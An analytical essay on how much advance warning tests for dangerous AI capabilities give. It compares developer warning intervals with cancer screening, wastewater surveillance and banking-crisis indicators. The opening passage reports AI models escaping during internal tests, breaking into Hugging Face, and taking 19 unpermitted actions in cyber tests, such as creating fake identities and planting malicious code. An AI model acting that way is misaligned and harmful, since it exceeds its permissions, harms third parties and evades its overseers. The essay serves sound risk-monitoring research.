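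Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have separately described escapes during internal tests that were similar to the break-in. The UK institute documented 19 actions that models took without permission during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting such events as warning signs would have given a different, and perhaps earlier, signal than the ratings did.

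### The intervals together

| Warning | Date | What followed | Date | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sees a substantial probability that its next model may need ASL-3 | 24 Feb 2025 | Anthropic activates ASL-3 | 22 May 2025 | 87 days |
| OpenAI expects models to reach High in biology | 18 June 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High | 17 July 2025 | 29 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reaches the cyber alert threshold | by 1 Aug 2025 | No critical level by May 2026 | – | at least 9 months |
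| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reaches the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction | 1 Aug 2025 | No critical level by May 2026 | – | at least 9 months |
| OpenAI expects models to reach High in cyber | 19 Nov 2025 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | 5 Feb 2026 | 78 days |
| OpenAI treats a model as High in cyber for the first time | 5 Feb 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | 1 Sept 2026 | 208 days |
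| A model beats the UK institute's small network | April 2026 | Two models beat its hardest network | reported 1 Dec 2026 | 7–8 months |
| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical in cyber | 7 Aug 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | 1 Sept 2026 | 25 days |
| The same notice | 7 Aug 2026 | Agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | minus 1 to 5 weeks |

Six rows contain a completed interval to a threshold or a harder test, with a median of about 83 days. The two unfinished Google DeepMind intervals are already longer than any of the completed ones, and including them raises the median to about 148 days.

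The spread matters more here than the median. The logarithms of the six completed intervals have a standard deviation σ of about 0.94, which exceeds the 0.8 used for the hypothetical wide spread. Four of the six intervals are shorter than four months. If future intervals followed a lognormal distribution with the same median and spread as these six, one in twenty would be shorter than about 17 days. Correcting for the small sample lowers this to 10 days. In that time, a company can switch on protections it already has, but it can hardly build new ones.

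These figures are rough because there are so few of them and because the company usually chose both when to publish a warning and when to launch the model that ended the interval. The intervals therefore partly reflect its product schedule. OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities during training and probably knew more in June 2025 than it had made public, which would make the true lead time longer than 29 days. A company could also make its intervals appear longer by publishing vaguer warnings earlier.

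The end dates have the opposite problem, because Anthropic activated ASL-3, and OpenAI applied its High safeguards in both areas, without knowing whether their models had crossed the thresholds. The true crossing may have come later, or with a different model. Of the company ratings in the table, only Astra's Critical rating rests on a finding that the model has the ability. Two of the intervals end with that rating, so they are not independent evidence.

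Most importantly, every row except the Hugging Face break-in ends at a threshold, so it leaves out the time between a model gaining an ability and that ability causing harm. The break-in did end in harm, but much less than the disasters the thresholds are meant to prevent. Nobody has observed the full lead time of an AI-enabled biological attack.

### Progress that changes speed

Warning times have varied partly because AI has not improved at a steady rate. METR tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In a March 2025 paper, METR reported that this horizon had been doubling about every 7 months. In November 2026, it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

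Suppose a developer puts its alert threshold at one level of ability and its capability threshold at k times that level. If ability doubles every d months, the time between the two is

d × log₂(k).

With k = 4, that is two doublings, which gives the developer 14 months at the older rate and just over 7 at the newer one. The developer's thresholds and tests are the same in both cases.

In March 2025, the best model's time horizon was about an hour. At the doubling rate METR had just published, reaching 27 hours would have taken about 4.8 doublings, or 33 months, until the end of 2027. Public models reached it by November 2026, after 20 months, on a newer and harder set of tasks. A response plan due to finish a few months before the expected date would have been about ten months late.

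Abilities also grow at different speeds. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. In cybersecurity, the average success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so its doubling time is a better guide to cyberattacks than to biology, where laboratory skill and access to materials also limit what a person can do with a model's advice.

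### Jumps between models

Even if progress is smooth, a developer sees it in steps, one model at a time. If ability doubles every 3.6 months and a company finishes a new model every four months, each model is a little more than twice as capable as the last. An alert threshold set at half the critical level could then give no warning, because one model might fall just below the threshold and the next just above the critical level. If ability doubled every 7 months instead, each model would be about 1.5 times as capable as the last, and at least one would land between the two levels. Testing a model at several points during training has a similar effect to smaller steps.

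Google DeepMind's safety buffer works only if models' capabilities don't grow enough to cross it between two regular rounds of tests. According to the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, the company also tests whenever it detects a significant jump in capabilities, which is why it ran the full set of tests on Deep Think.

Some recent capability gains have been large. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quoted in the newsletter kenhuangus, reports a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many tests. On the UK institute's hardest network, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. A measure that recorded only whether a model finished the task would have shown no intermediate rise in risk between the two.

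This sort of result depends partly on how testers score the work. Breaking into a network takes many steps, and a model that fails at one of them gets no credit for the others. A model that completes each of 20 independent steps with probability 0.8 finishes the job about 1% of the time, while one with a probability of 0.99 finishes about 82% of the time. A test that records how far each attempt got would show the improvement in between and give some warning that the pass rate was about to rise.

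### Tests that reach their ceiling

A test gives a useful early warning only while scores can still rise. On Google DeepMind's main cyber benchmark, Deep Think solved 4 of 12 hard challenges in August 2025. By November, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12. The company had already added a second set of 13 harder challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of those from start to finish. It also retired its other cyber tests because they added little information.

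In three months, results on the same benchmark went from showing moderate ability to nearly reaching the maximum score, and results on its replacement began at zero. Neither result gives a good estimate of the distance to the critical level. A model that solves 11 of 12 problems might be just above that difficulty or far above it, and a model that scores zero could be slightly or very far below the level needed. The alert threshold couldn't provide new information either, because every leading model had triggered it since 2025. Google DeepMind had to rely on extra testing of each new model to find out whether it was getting closer to the critical level.

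Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that material about those flaws had appeared in the model's training data, which would inflate the score, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Preparing the new benchmark took time while the company was trying to decide whether the model was Critical.

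Contaminated tests can also create false alarms. OpenAI cautions that ChatGPT agent, which can search the internet, may look up answers to questions meant to test its reasoning, in which case a high score would exaggerate its reasoning ability.

These problems lengthen the detection delay as models improve, because developers have to rely more on slow tests such as laboratory trials and real break-in attempts.

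### Abilities that appear with better prompts and tools

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent card describes its results as a lower bound, since better prompts, further training, longer runs or additional tools could reveal more capability. People outside the company may find these improvements months after release. Those months count as detection delay, because someone with the right method could have seen the sign on the day of release.

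Companies try to limit this delay by testing versions of a model that should score highly. For Claude 3.7, Anthropic tested six versions from different stages of training, including some trained only to be helpful, without the usual refusals. Different versions did best in different areas, and the company gave its decision-makers the highest score from any version. Testing only the final model might have produced a lower score and given the company less reason to expect that the next model would need ASL-3.

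More computation doesn't always reveal more ability. Google DeepMind ran its cyber tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which uses extra computing power on a problem. After accounting for cost, the model did considerably worse in this mode than without it. Even with a lot of extra computation, the results did not suggest greater ability. Developers therefore can't just test the most expensive configuration and treat its result as the upper limit.

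### How fast an ability spreads

The public needs more than good protections at the first company to develop a dangerous ability, because others will develop it too. The policy researcher Helen Toner has called the interval before an ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", which society can use to prepare. In its June 2025 notice, OpenAI warned that not every organisation would take the same precautions and that AI abilities in biology might soon be widely accessible.

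Among the leading companies, this interval can be short. Anthropic activated its stronger protections against biological and similar weapons on 22 May 2025, OpenAI did so on 17 July, and Google DeepMind reported its alert on 1 August, 71 days after Anthropic acted. The companies used different definitions and acted as a precaution, so the close timing doesn't prove that their models became equally dangerous at about the same time. But a company that paused in May 2025 to protect the public from its own model would have gained perhaps two months before the others faced the same decision.

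Progress in cyber abilities has been less even. OpenAI treated a model as High in February 2026, while Google DeepMind still placed its models below its own critical level in May. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners through Project Glasswing. It released a safer version in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. In April, Mythos Preview had been the first model to beat a particular network, and by December two OpenAI models had taken over a harder one. On that measure, a rival needed at most eight months to overtake it, and possibly less, because the models existed before the institute published its results.

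Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed models by some months. The delay gives defenders time to fix software flaws or improve controls on dangerous materials, but its length depends on the ability in question. An ability that relies mostly on general reasoning may spread as soon as open models reason well enough, while one that relies on specialised training data or expensive tools could take longer.

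## What do disease screening and epidemic surveillance show about variable warning time?

The AI record contains only a few intervals, but medicine has far more cases. Screening programmes look for cancers before patients notice symptoms, and health agencies look for epidemics before hospitals fill up. In both fields the warning time varies widely, and researchers have spent decades working out how this affects regular testing.

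### The period when a test can find a disease

Many cancers go through a stage when a test could find them but the patient has no symptoms. The length of this stage is called the sojourn time. It corresponds to the lead time of an AI warning sign, with the first symptoms in place of the harm. Screening researchers use "lead time" for a shorter period, from the test that finds the cancer to the date when symptoms would have revealed it. Here, "time gained" means that shorter period, which equals the sojourn time minus the detection delay.

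The statisticians Marvin Zelen and Manning Feinleib laid the foundations of the theory in a 1969 paper, whose first page Hanley, Liu and Saarela (2016) reproduce in *Fitting a Model of the Mortality Reductions Produced by One/Several Rounds*. Zelen and Feinleib treated a disease as a passage from a pre-clinical state to a clinical one and showed how to estimate the average time that screening gains, using what doctors can observe. They considered only programmes that examine each person once, and left repeated examinations for a later paper. They also studied diseases that may never leave the pre-clinical state. When a test finds a case that would never have progressed, it has detected the disease correctly, but its warning of later harm is a false alarm.

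Nobody can observe a sojourn time directly, since doctors treat the cancers they find. *A note on the catch-up time method* describes a common way to estimate the average, which uses the relation

prevalence = incidence × mean sojourn time.

For example, if a first round of screening finds hidden cancer in 4 of every 1,000 people, and 2 in every 1,000 would normally develop symptoms each year, the mean sojourn time is two years. This calculation doesn't show how much sojourn times vary, and they can vary widely. In a model of pancreatic cancer from *Quantifying the potential benefits of early detection for pancreatic cancer*, they range from 1 to 227 months, with a median of 36.

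### A yearly test for a two-year disease

Suppose everyone takes a perfect test once a year. If every sojourn time is exactly two years, a test will always find the cancer before it causes symptoms. If sojourn times instead follow an exponential distribution with a mean of two years, about 21% of cancers cause symptoms before a test can find them. Under this distribution, a hidden cancer has the same chance of causing symptoms in the next month however long it has been there. *Estimate of overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography* reports that several breast cancer studies have fitted this distribution to their data.

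To get the 21%, let m be the mean sojourn time and T the time between tests. A cancer that becomes detectable u years before the next test will surface first with probability 1 − exp(−u/m). New cancers can start at any point between two tests, so u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. Averaging over those values gives

share surfacing between tests = 1 − (m/T)(1 − exp(−T/m)).

With m = 2 and T = 1, the share is 1 − 2 × (1 − 0.607), or 21%. If all sojourn times are equal, the share is zero when m is at least T, and 1 − m/T otherwise.

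| Time between tests | Share surfacing if every sojourn time is 2 years | Share surfacing if sojourn times are exponential with mean 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 6% |
| 6 months | 0% | 12% |
| 1 year | 0% | 21% |
| 2 years | 0% | 37% |
| 4 years | 50% | 57% |

If warning times are exponentially distributed and tests are frequent, the share of cases missed is about T/(2m), where T is the interval between tests and m is the mean warning time. Halving the interval therefore roughly halves the number of missed cases. Reducing the missed share to 5% would require a test every two and a half months.

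Testing about as often as the average sojourn time can still leave many cases to surface between tests. *Modelling the overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography screening* estimates a mean sojourn time of just under one year for British women aged 40 to 49, and suggests yearly screening for that reason. But if sojourn times are exponentially distributed with a mean of one year, 37% of cancers will surface between yearly tests, even if the tests never miss anything.

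Finding a case before it surfaces is also not enough if the response takes time. If the response takes r years, the formula becomes

late rate = 1 − exp(−r/m) × (m/T)(1 − exp(−T/m)).

With a mean of two years and a response time of six months, yearly tests give a late rate of 39% and quarterly tests 27%. Even continuous testing would leave it at 22%, because that share of cases lasts less than six months. Getting below 22% requires a faster response or a test that detects the disease earlier.

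### Regular tests miss the fast cases

The cancers that screening misses are mostly the fast ones. Suppose half of all cancers have a sojourn time of three months and half have one of two years. A yearly test catches all of the slow cancers but only a quarter of the fast ones, so slow cancers make up 80% of those found. The average sojourn time is about 1.7 years for the cancers found, compared with about 1.1 years for all cancers.

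Screening is more likely to catch tumours with long sojourn times, meaning those that spend longer detectable before they cause symptoms. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling, and *The screening mammography paradox* compares it to the way we are more likely to see shooting stars with long arcs. The bias is especially serious in breast cancer because aggressive tumours grow faster and so have shorter sojourn times. Patients whose cancers are found by screening would have done better than average even without it. Some tumours cause symptoms before a mammogram can detect them, and the paper counts their sojourn times as negative.

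If sojourn times are exponentially distributed with a mean of two years, the cancers found at a first screening have a mean sojourn time of four years. On average, two of those years remain. An estimate based only on these cases would therefore put the mean sojourn time at twice its true value.

The record of AI warnings probably has a similar bias. Nearly all of its intervals begin with a sign that a company or a government institute noticed. An ability that went from undetectable to dangerous between two rounds of tests would be missing from the record, unless it caused an incident that drew attention, as the Hugging Face break-in did. The median of 83 days for completed intervals may therefore be too long. Leaving out unfinished intervals shortens the median, and there are too few cases to tell which bias is larger.

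### When earlier detection changes nothing

If a man is diagnosed with cancer when symptoms appear at 67 and dies of it at 70, his recorded survival is three years. If screening had found the same cancer at 64 and treatment had made no difference, he would still have died at 70, but his recorded survival would have been six years. This is lead-time bias, which *What might explain deprivation-specific differences in the excess hazard of breast cancer* defines as longer recorded survival with no improvement in prognosis.

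Researchers can try to subtract the extra years. The usual correction assumes exponentially distributed sojourn times with mean m and subtracts m(1 − exp(−t/m)) years for a patient still alive t years after diagnosis. *Lead-Time Corrected Effect on Breast Cancer Survival in Germany* uses a mean of 3.7 years for women in their fifties. For a woman in that group who is alive five years after screening found her cancer, the correction removes about 2.7 years. Because the adjustment is so large, the result depends heavily on the assumed mean.

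A randomised trial avoids the problem by comparing deaths in a screened group with deaths in an unscreened one. The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening did this with about 200,000 women. One group had a yearly blood test, followed by an ultrasound scan if the result looked suspicious. Lange, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the trial in *Can ovarian cancer screening work?*, focusing on the most common and deadly type of the disease. The yearly tests had found 88% of the cancers diagnosed during the screening years, but the trial showed no significant reduction in deaths.

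Lange and colleagues estimate that this cancer spends an average of 0.29 years, or three and a half months, in an early stage that the tests can detect, then another year and a half in a late stage without symptoms. By the formula above, 72% of cases would pass through the early stage between two yearly tests. The programme usually found the cancer before the patient noticed it, but too late for treatment to help much. In the researchers' simulations, continuing to screen until 2020 would have reduced deaths by at most 15%. A 20% reduction would require tests that could detect the cancer for a full year while it was in the early stage, and that caught at least 70% of cases in that time.

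An AI developer can make both of these mistakes. If it lowers its alert threshold, every future warning will come earlier and its record of advance notice will improve, but the public is safer only if the developer also starts work on safeguards sooner. A test that identifies a dangerous model before anyone misuses it can still come too late to prevent the theft of the model's weights.

### COVID-19 in wastewater

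People with COVID-19 shed the virus into the sewers, often before they take a test. During the pandemic, many cities measured virus levels in wastewater, hoping for early warning of each wave.

In the Boston area, wastewater gave early warning of COVID-19 cases in the first wave but not in the second. In *Metrics to relate COVID-19 wastewater data to clinical testing dynamics*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) analysed samples from a Massachusetts treatment plant from March 2020 to May 2021. They modelled the delay between an infected person's viral shedding and that person's clinical test. Until mid-August 2020, the wastewater signal came an average of 6.2 days before the cases (95% interval 2.7 to 10.1 days). In the second wave it came about one day after them, a lag too small to distinguish from zero.

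The likely reason is that clinical testing had become much faster. In March 2020 the state ran at most about 5,000 tests a day, so many people waited a long time for a test or never got one. As capacity grew, case counts began to show changes as early as wastewater did. Wastewater's lead over reported cases is the difference between the two methods' detection delays, so it can disappear when clinical testing improves.

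Results from elsewhere vary just as much. The review *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine* collects figures from Greece and Canada, and *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy* compares the dates of peaks. *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2* (Liabeuf, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) covers more than five years in Montpellier, France. *Statistical Relationship Between Wastewater Data and Case Notifications for COVID-19 Surveillance* (Haraguchi, 2025) uses weekly data from 107 American counties.

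| Place and period | Lead over cases | Lead over hospital admissions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston area, first wave | 6.2 days | – | Xiao and colleagues |
| Boston area, second wave | none | – | Xiao and colleagues |
| Attica, Greece, over six months | 5 days | 8 days | *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine* |
| Ottawa and Hamilton, before mass vaccination | 5–10 days | 10–14 days | *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine* |
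| Ottawa and Hamilton, after mass vaccination | none | 3–4 days | *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine* |
| Veneto, Italy | 5.2 days | 4.25 days | *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy* |
| Montpellier, 2020–2025 | 10 ± 7 days | 19 ± 7 days (several hospital measures) | Liabeuf and colleagues |
| 107 US counties, 2020–2023 | 0 weeks | – | Haraguchi |

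These studies measured the lead in different ways. Weekly totals like Haraguchi's can hide a lead of two or three days. Liabeuf and colleagues shifted their wastewater data one day at a time, from 30 days ahead of each health measure to 15 days behind it, and looked for the shift with the strongest correlation. The best shifts ranged from 2.5 to 30 days ahead, and 30 days was the longest lead they tested. In 13.5% of the statistically significant comparisons, the wastewater data trailed the health measure.

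Liabeuf and colleagues caution that they found these leads in retrospect and did not test a forecast. An official who sees a rise in the wastewater signal has to decide whether to open more hospital beds during the wave, but the best shift for that wave can be known only after it ends. Earlier waves suggest anything from a few days to several weeks.

For hospitals, wastewater's lead over admissions matters more than its lead over cases. Better testing should also affect the lead over admissions less, because people go to hospital when they are ill enough. That lead still fell in Ottawa and Hamilton, from at least 10 days to 3 or 4. New variants and growing immunity may have changed how quickly people became seriously ill or how much virus they shed. *Wastewater-based Epidemiology for COVID-19 Surveillance and Beyond* points out that wastewater is also slow to show that a wave is ending, since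 people go on shedding virus after the worst of the illness.

Waiting for the next sample uses up part of a short lead. *Wastewater pandemic preparedness* cites reports that wastewater signals precede rises in case counts by 2 to 14 days, and an argument that 4 days is the most plausible lead. If the lead is always four days and a city samples once a week, 43% of rises will show up in case counts before the next wastewater sample. Laboratory work adds to the delay.

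Wastewater monitoring can be valuable even when it gives no advance warning. In Munich, over five years, infection waves in wastewater and in patients' tests moved in parallel. But when mandatory testing stopped, reported cases no longer reflected the true number of infections, according to *When Testing Went Quiet, the Sewers Kept Talking*. Wastewater then gave the city a second source of information that did not depend on people getting tested. For an AI developer, too, a second kind of warning sign can be worth having if it is likely to work when the first one fails.

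### Dengue alerts and their errors

Mosquitoes spread dengue, a viral disease whose outbreaks depend partly on the weather. Health services can kill mosquitoes and remove the standing water where they breed, but *Early warning and response system for dengue outbreaks* notes that they often do so when an outbreak is already declining. Several countries therefore use models to predict outbreaks.

A model in *AI-based prediction of dengue incidence using climatic, environmental, and socio-demographic factors* issues an alert one month ahead if it predicts that a district's cases will exceed the 75th percentile of past months. In a test on 2022 data, it flagged 82% of the months with high case numbers, and 31% of its alerts were false alarms. Fixing the lead time at one month turns uncertainty about timing into uncertainty about whether an alert is right.

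The share of false alarms depends heavily on how common outbreaks are. The published figures imply that about 39% of the months in the test had high case numbers. If only 1% had, a model equally good at telling high months from low ones would be wrong in about 97% of its alerts. Catastrophes are rare, so a test for them must be far more accurate than this dengue model for most of its alarms to be real.

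Even within one country, the lead time can depend strongly on the disease. The system in *The Early Warning and Response System (EWARS-TDR) for dengue outbreaks* predicted outbreaks of three mosquito-borne diseases in Colombia: dengue 3 to 5 weeks ahead, Zika 6 to 10 weeks ahead and chikungunya 10 to 13 weeks ahead. In Mexico, the lead time for Zika was only 4 to 5 weeks. The paper describes 6 to 10 weeks as enough for a timely response. When there is less time, it recommends concentrating on the places where transmission is highest, which means identifying those places beforehand.

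A later version of the system has several levels of alarm, with a larger response at each level. In the municipalities studied in *Enabling countries to manage outbreaks*, it detected at least 80% of outbreaks, but in the worst case only 60% of its alarms were correct. With graduated alarms, a false alarm wastes less effort because the first response to a doubtful signal can be small.

### What applies to AI tests

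The test-interval formula assumes that new cases can start at any time between tests. That assumption fits abilities that users discover through better prompts or new tools after a model's release. It fits less well when an ability arrives with a new model, because the developer can test that model before releasing it. Length bias still applies as long as some abilities develop faster than others and developers test only at intervals.

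AI developers can partly control the length of their detectable window. *Quantifying Overdiagnosis for Multicancer Detection Tests* stresses that the detectable stage of a cancer depends on the screening technology as well as on biology. A more sensitive test lengthens that stage without slowing the tumour. Scoring partial progress on a dangerous task likewise makes an AI test more sensitive and lengthens the detectable window.

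The biggest difference between cancer screening and AI is the amount of data. The ovarian trial included 1,553 cases of the cancer that Lange and colleagues studied. If researchers could observe that many exponential sojourn times directly, they would know the mean to within about 5%. With only six, the number of completed intervals in the AI record, the true mean could plausibly be anywhere from half to 2.7 times the observed average. Even this range is too narrow, because the AI intervals come from different companies and kinds of risk.

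Data from thousands of patients don't settle the matter either, because sojourn times can't be observed directly. *Stage‐ and histology‐specific sensitivity for the detection of lung cancer* compares estimates from two large trials for the earliest stage of one type of lung cancer. For men, the mean time in this stage was 1.8 years in the first trial and 3.6 in the second. But the second trial's fitted distribution is so skewed that its median is only about 3 months, compared with 19 months in the first, which implies a much shorter typical warning despite the longer mean. Planners who saw only the means would wrongly conclude that the first trial's estimate called for more frequent tests.

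Medical researchers can expect tumours to grow about as fast in next year's patients as in last year's, but AI developers can't assume that capabilities will keep growing at the same rate. METR's estimate of how long it takes for the length of tasks AI models can complete to double has roughly halved since March 2025.

A cancer screening programme can do a great deal of good by catching 79% of cases before symptoms appear, but that rate is too low for a developer trying to prevent a single catastrophe. A warehouse's targets for running out of stock would also be too lax.

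## What have bank regulators learned from crisis indicators with irregular timing?

Banking crises resemble AI disasters more closely than cancers do. Such crises are rare and very damaging, and nobody knows how long a boom will last before a crisis ends it. Regulators can soften a crisis by making banks hold more capital beforehand, but banks need about a year to raise it. Since the 1990s, economists have looked for warning signs that come early enough. In 2010, regulators created a safeguard that responds to one of these signs, and many have since decided to keep part of it in place even in normal times.

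### Signals and false alarms

One widely used method began with currency crises, in which a country's money suddenly loses much of its value. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) tracked statistics such as exports and the real exchange rate, which compares a country's prices with those abroad. Crossing a set threshold counts as a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months. If none does, the signal was a false alarm. A more sensitive threshold misses fewer crises but sets off more false alarms, so the economists chose thresholds to balance missed crises against false alarms.

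To compare indicators, economists take the share of calm months in which an indicator gives a signal and divide it by the share of pre-crisis months in which it does. They call the result the noise-to-signal ratio, N. An indicator with a ratio of 1 signals equally often in both kinds of month and is useless. If a crisis follows a share p of all months, the probability that a signal is correct is

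p / (p + (1 − p) × N).

Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart (2000), in *Early Warning System*, applied the method to 29 banking crises and 87 currency crises in 25 countries. Some of their results are:

| Indicator and type of crisis | Crises it signalled | Noise-to-signal ratio | Chance of a crisis at any time | Chance after a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate, currency crises | 58% | 0.22 | 27% | 62% |
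| Real exchange rate, banking crises | 52% | 0.35 | 10% | 24% |
| Stock prices, banking crises | 76% | 0.46 | 12% | 23% |
| Gap between domestic and foreign interest rates, banking crises | 100% | 0.73 | 12% | 16% |
| Imports, banking crises | 64% | 1.75 | 10% | 6% |

The interest rate gap signalled every banking crisis, but it gave so many false alarms that a signal barely changed the odds of a crisis. The real exchange rate missed nearly half of banking crises, and three out of four of its signals were false. As with the dengue alerts, rarity explains much of this high share of false signals. By the formula, if banking crises had been as common as currency crises, 51% of the same indicator's signals would have been right.

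Goldstein and colleagues summarize work on individual banks in Latin America that suggests a measure of safeguards can miss most problems. The ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to judge whether a bank is safe, signalled only 7% of the problems, while the spread between a bank's lending and deposit rates signalled 73%.

A 24-month window also hides the lead time. As *Some Policy Issues Regarding an Early Warning System* points out, the method gives equal credit to a signal 12 months before a crisis and one a month before. The paper therefore calculates the average number of months between each indicator's first signal and the crisis. The more reliable indicators also signalled more persistently as a crisis approached. But an average doesn't show how many crises came soon after the first signal. Later studies of banking crises have found useful signals from one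 to four years ahead.

After several Asian currencies collapsed in 1997, many people concluded that nobody could have forecast the crises. Kaminsky (2000) examined 102 crises in 20 countries and disagreed, finding that the Asian economies had been in distress beforehand, as economies usually are before a crisis. Edison, in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, found that the signals approach did fairly well at anticipating some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 but had several weaknesses. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, these weaknesses include many false alarms and an inability to predict exactly when a crisis will come. *Trip Wires and Speed Bumps*, a paper on developing countries, argues that governments would do more to prevent crises by curbing financial risks directly than by relying on early warning systems.

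### Early enough to act, but not too early

In *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, Drehmann and Juselius (2012) worked out what regulators need from an early warning indicator. The signal should come at least a year and a half to two years before the crisis, because data arrive late, officials watch a trend for some time before acting, and banks need time to comply. It should come no more than about five years ahead, because booms are popular while people are making money and buying homes, and officials who intervene too soon will be told that this time is different. The signal should also persist, since one that keeps switching on and off makes it unclear whether to act, and officials should be able to understand why the indicator works.

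Drehmann and Juselius relaxed the minimum lead to one year and tested four indicators on data from 27 economies with 25 crises. The credit-to-GDP gap is the debt of households and companies, as a percentage of annual output, minus its long-run trend, so debt of 150% against a trend of 140% gives a gap of 10 points. The debt service ratio is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments. The other two indicators were economic growth and property prices relative to their trend.

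Each score below is the probability that an indicator signals more danger in a randomly chosen quarter before a crisis than in a randomly chosen calm one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator 1.

| Indicator | Score for a crisis at any time in the next five years | Score when each quarter before the crisis is tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 0.93 | about 0.8 throughout, highest in the second year before the crisis |
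| Debt service ratio | 0.91 | nearly 0.9 one quarter before, falling steadily at longer leads |
| Property price gap | 0.80 | highest two to three years before, then falling quickly |
| Economic growth | 0.75 | mostly no better than guessing |

Economic growth looked useful only because the five-year window was so wide. Many crises followed no slowdown, so a regulator waiting for one would have had no warning. The debt service ratio is most accurate one quarter before a crisis, which is too late because regulators need at least a year to act. The published version, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), confirms that the credit-to-GDP gap is best at longer horizons and the debt service ratio at shorter ones.

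Acting on a late signal can even do harm. Coudert and Idier (2017) look for indicators that work one to three years ahead because, they point out, requiring banks to hold more capital just before a crisis would make things worse for them.

### When a permanent safeguard is worth its cost

Drehmann and Juselius also used a simple model to show when a regulator should act on a signal. Let C be the cost of a crisis, e the share of that cost that extra capital would prevent, and r the cost of requiring the capital for a year. Requiring it is worthwhile if

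probability of a crisis × e × C > r.

If the indicator contains no information, the regulator should require the capital either always or never. Drehmann and Juselius note that requiring it in every period amounts to a permanent minimum standard. If the indicator is informative, the probability of a crisis depends on whether there is a signal, so the regulator can often do better by responding to it.

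For example, suppose that a crisis follows one year in 20, and that the indicator gives a signal before 80% of crises and in 20% of calm years. The probability of a crisis is then 17% after a signal and 1.3% without one. If the capital costs less than 1.3% of what it would save in a crisis, the regulator should require it all the time. If it costs between 1.3% and 17%, the regulator should require it only after a signal. If it costs more than 17%, it is never worthwhile.

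If half of the correct signals come too late for banks to respond, the probability of a crisis in a year without a usable signal rises to 3.8%, so permanent capital becomes worthwhile at almost three times the previous cost. A regulator should therefore be willing to pay more for a permanent safeguard when warning signs come too late more often.

### A buffer that follows the credit gap

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, mainly shareholders' money. The buffer is a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. Regulators can raise it when credit is growing too fast, then release it in a downturn so that banks can take losses and keep lending.

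The credit-to-GDP gap is the starting point for deciding how large the buffer should be. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis found that it was the best guide for building the buffer up. For deciding when to release it, they found that indicators such as credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, were better. These indicators move at the same time as the banks' troubles, which is when the buffer is needed but too late to build it.

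Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase in the countercyclical capital buffer, according to the Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024). A cut can take effect immediately. With the full 12 months' notice, a signal that comes less than a year before a crisis is too late for an increase to take effect beforehand, even if the regulator acts on the same day.

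### What the gap looked like at the time

A trend is hardest to estimate at the end of the data, which is where a regulator needs it. Suppose credit has risen from 100% to 120% of output in three years, and the regulator has to decide whether to act before knowing if the rise will last. If credit stays at 120%, economists will later conclude that the trend had risen and there was little excess credit. If it falls back to 100%, they will conclude that 120% was the peak of a boom.

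Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, recalculated the gap between the US credit-to-GDP ratio and its trend as officials would have seen it at the time, using several ways of estimating the trend. Later revisions were about as large as the gap and came almost entirely from changes in the estimated trend rather than corrections to the underlying data. With most methods, the original estimate had the wrong sign 25 to 40% of the time. When the original estimate was high enough to justify a capital buffer, the revised estimate was also that high in at most 40% of cases.

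Several of the methods would have given false alarms between 2001 and 2003. Edge and Meisenzahl estimate that a two-point buffer in mid-2003 could have left US banks $67 billion short of capital if they also wanted to keep a one-point margin above the requirement. They cite an estimate that each missing dollar of capital reduces lending by $1.86, which would mean about $125 billion less lending during the recovery from a recession.

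The gap can still predict crises, even if economists later revise it. When Drehmann and Juselius calculated their trends using only earlier quarters, the gap still gave good warning. The economist Julia Giese argues that it also gave advance warning of past crises in the UK, where the measurement problem does not appear to have been important. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a reply to critics, accepts many of their points but defends the gap as a robust single indicator across many countries and crises.

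Both sides can be right, because an indicator can do well on average over 25 crises and still be wrong about one country in one year. The gap is therefore a useful guide but a poor automatic trigger. Regulators can also look at household debt and borrowing from abroad. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann) found that these have recently been about as informative as total credit.

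### March 2020

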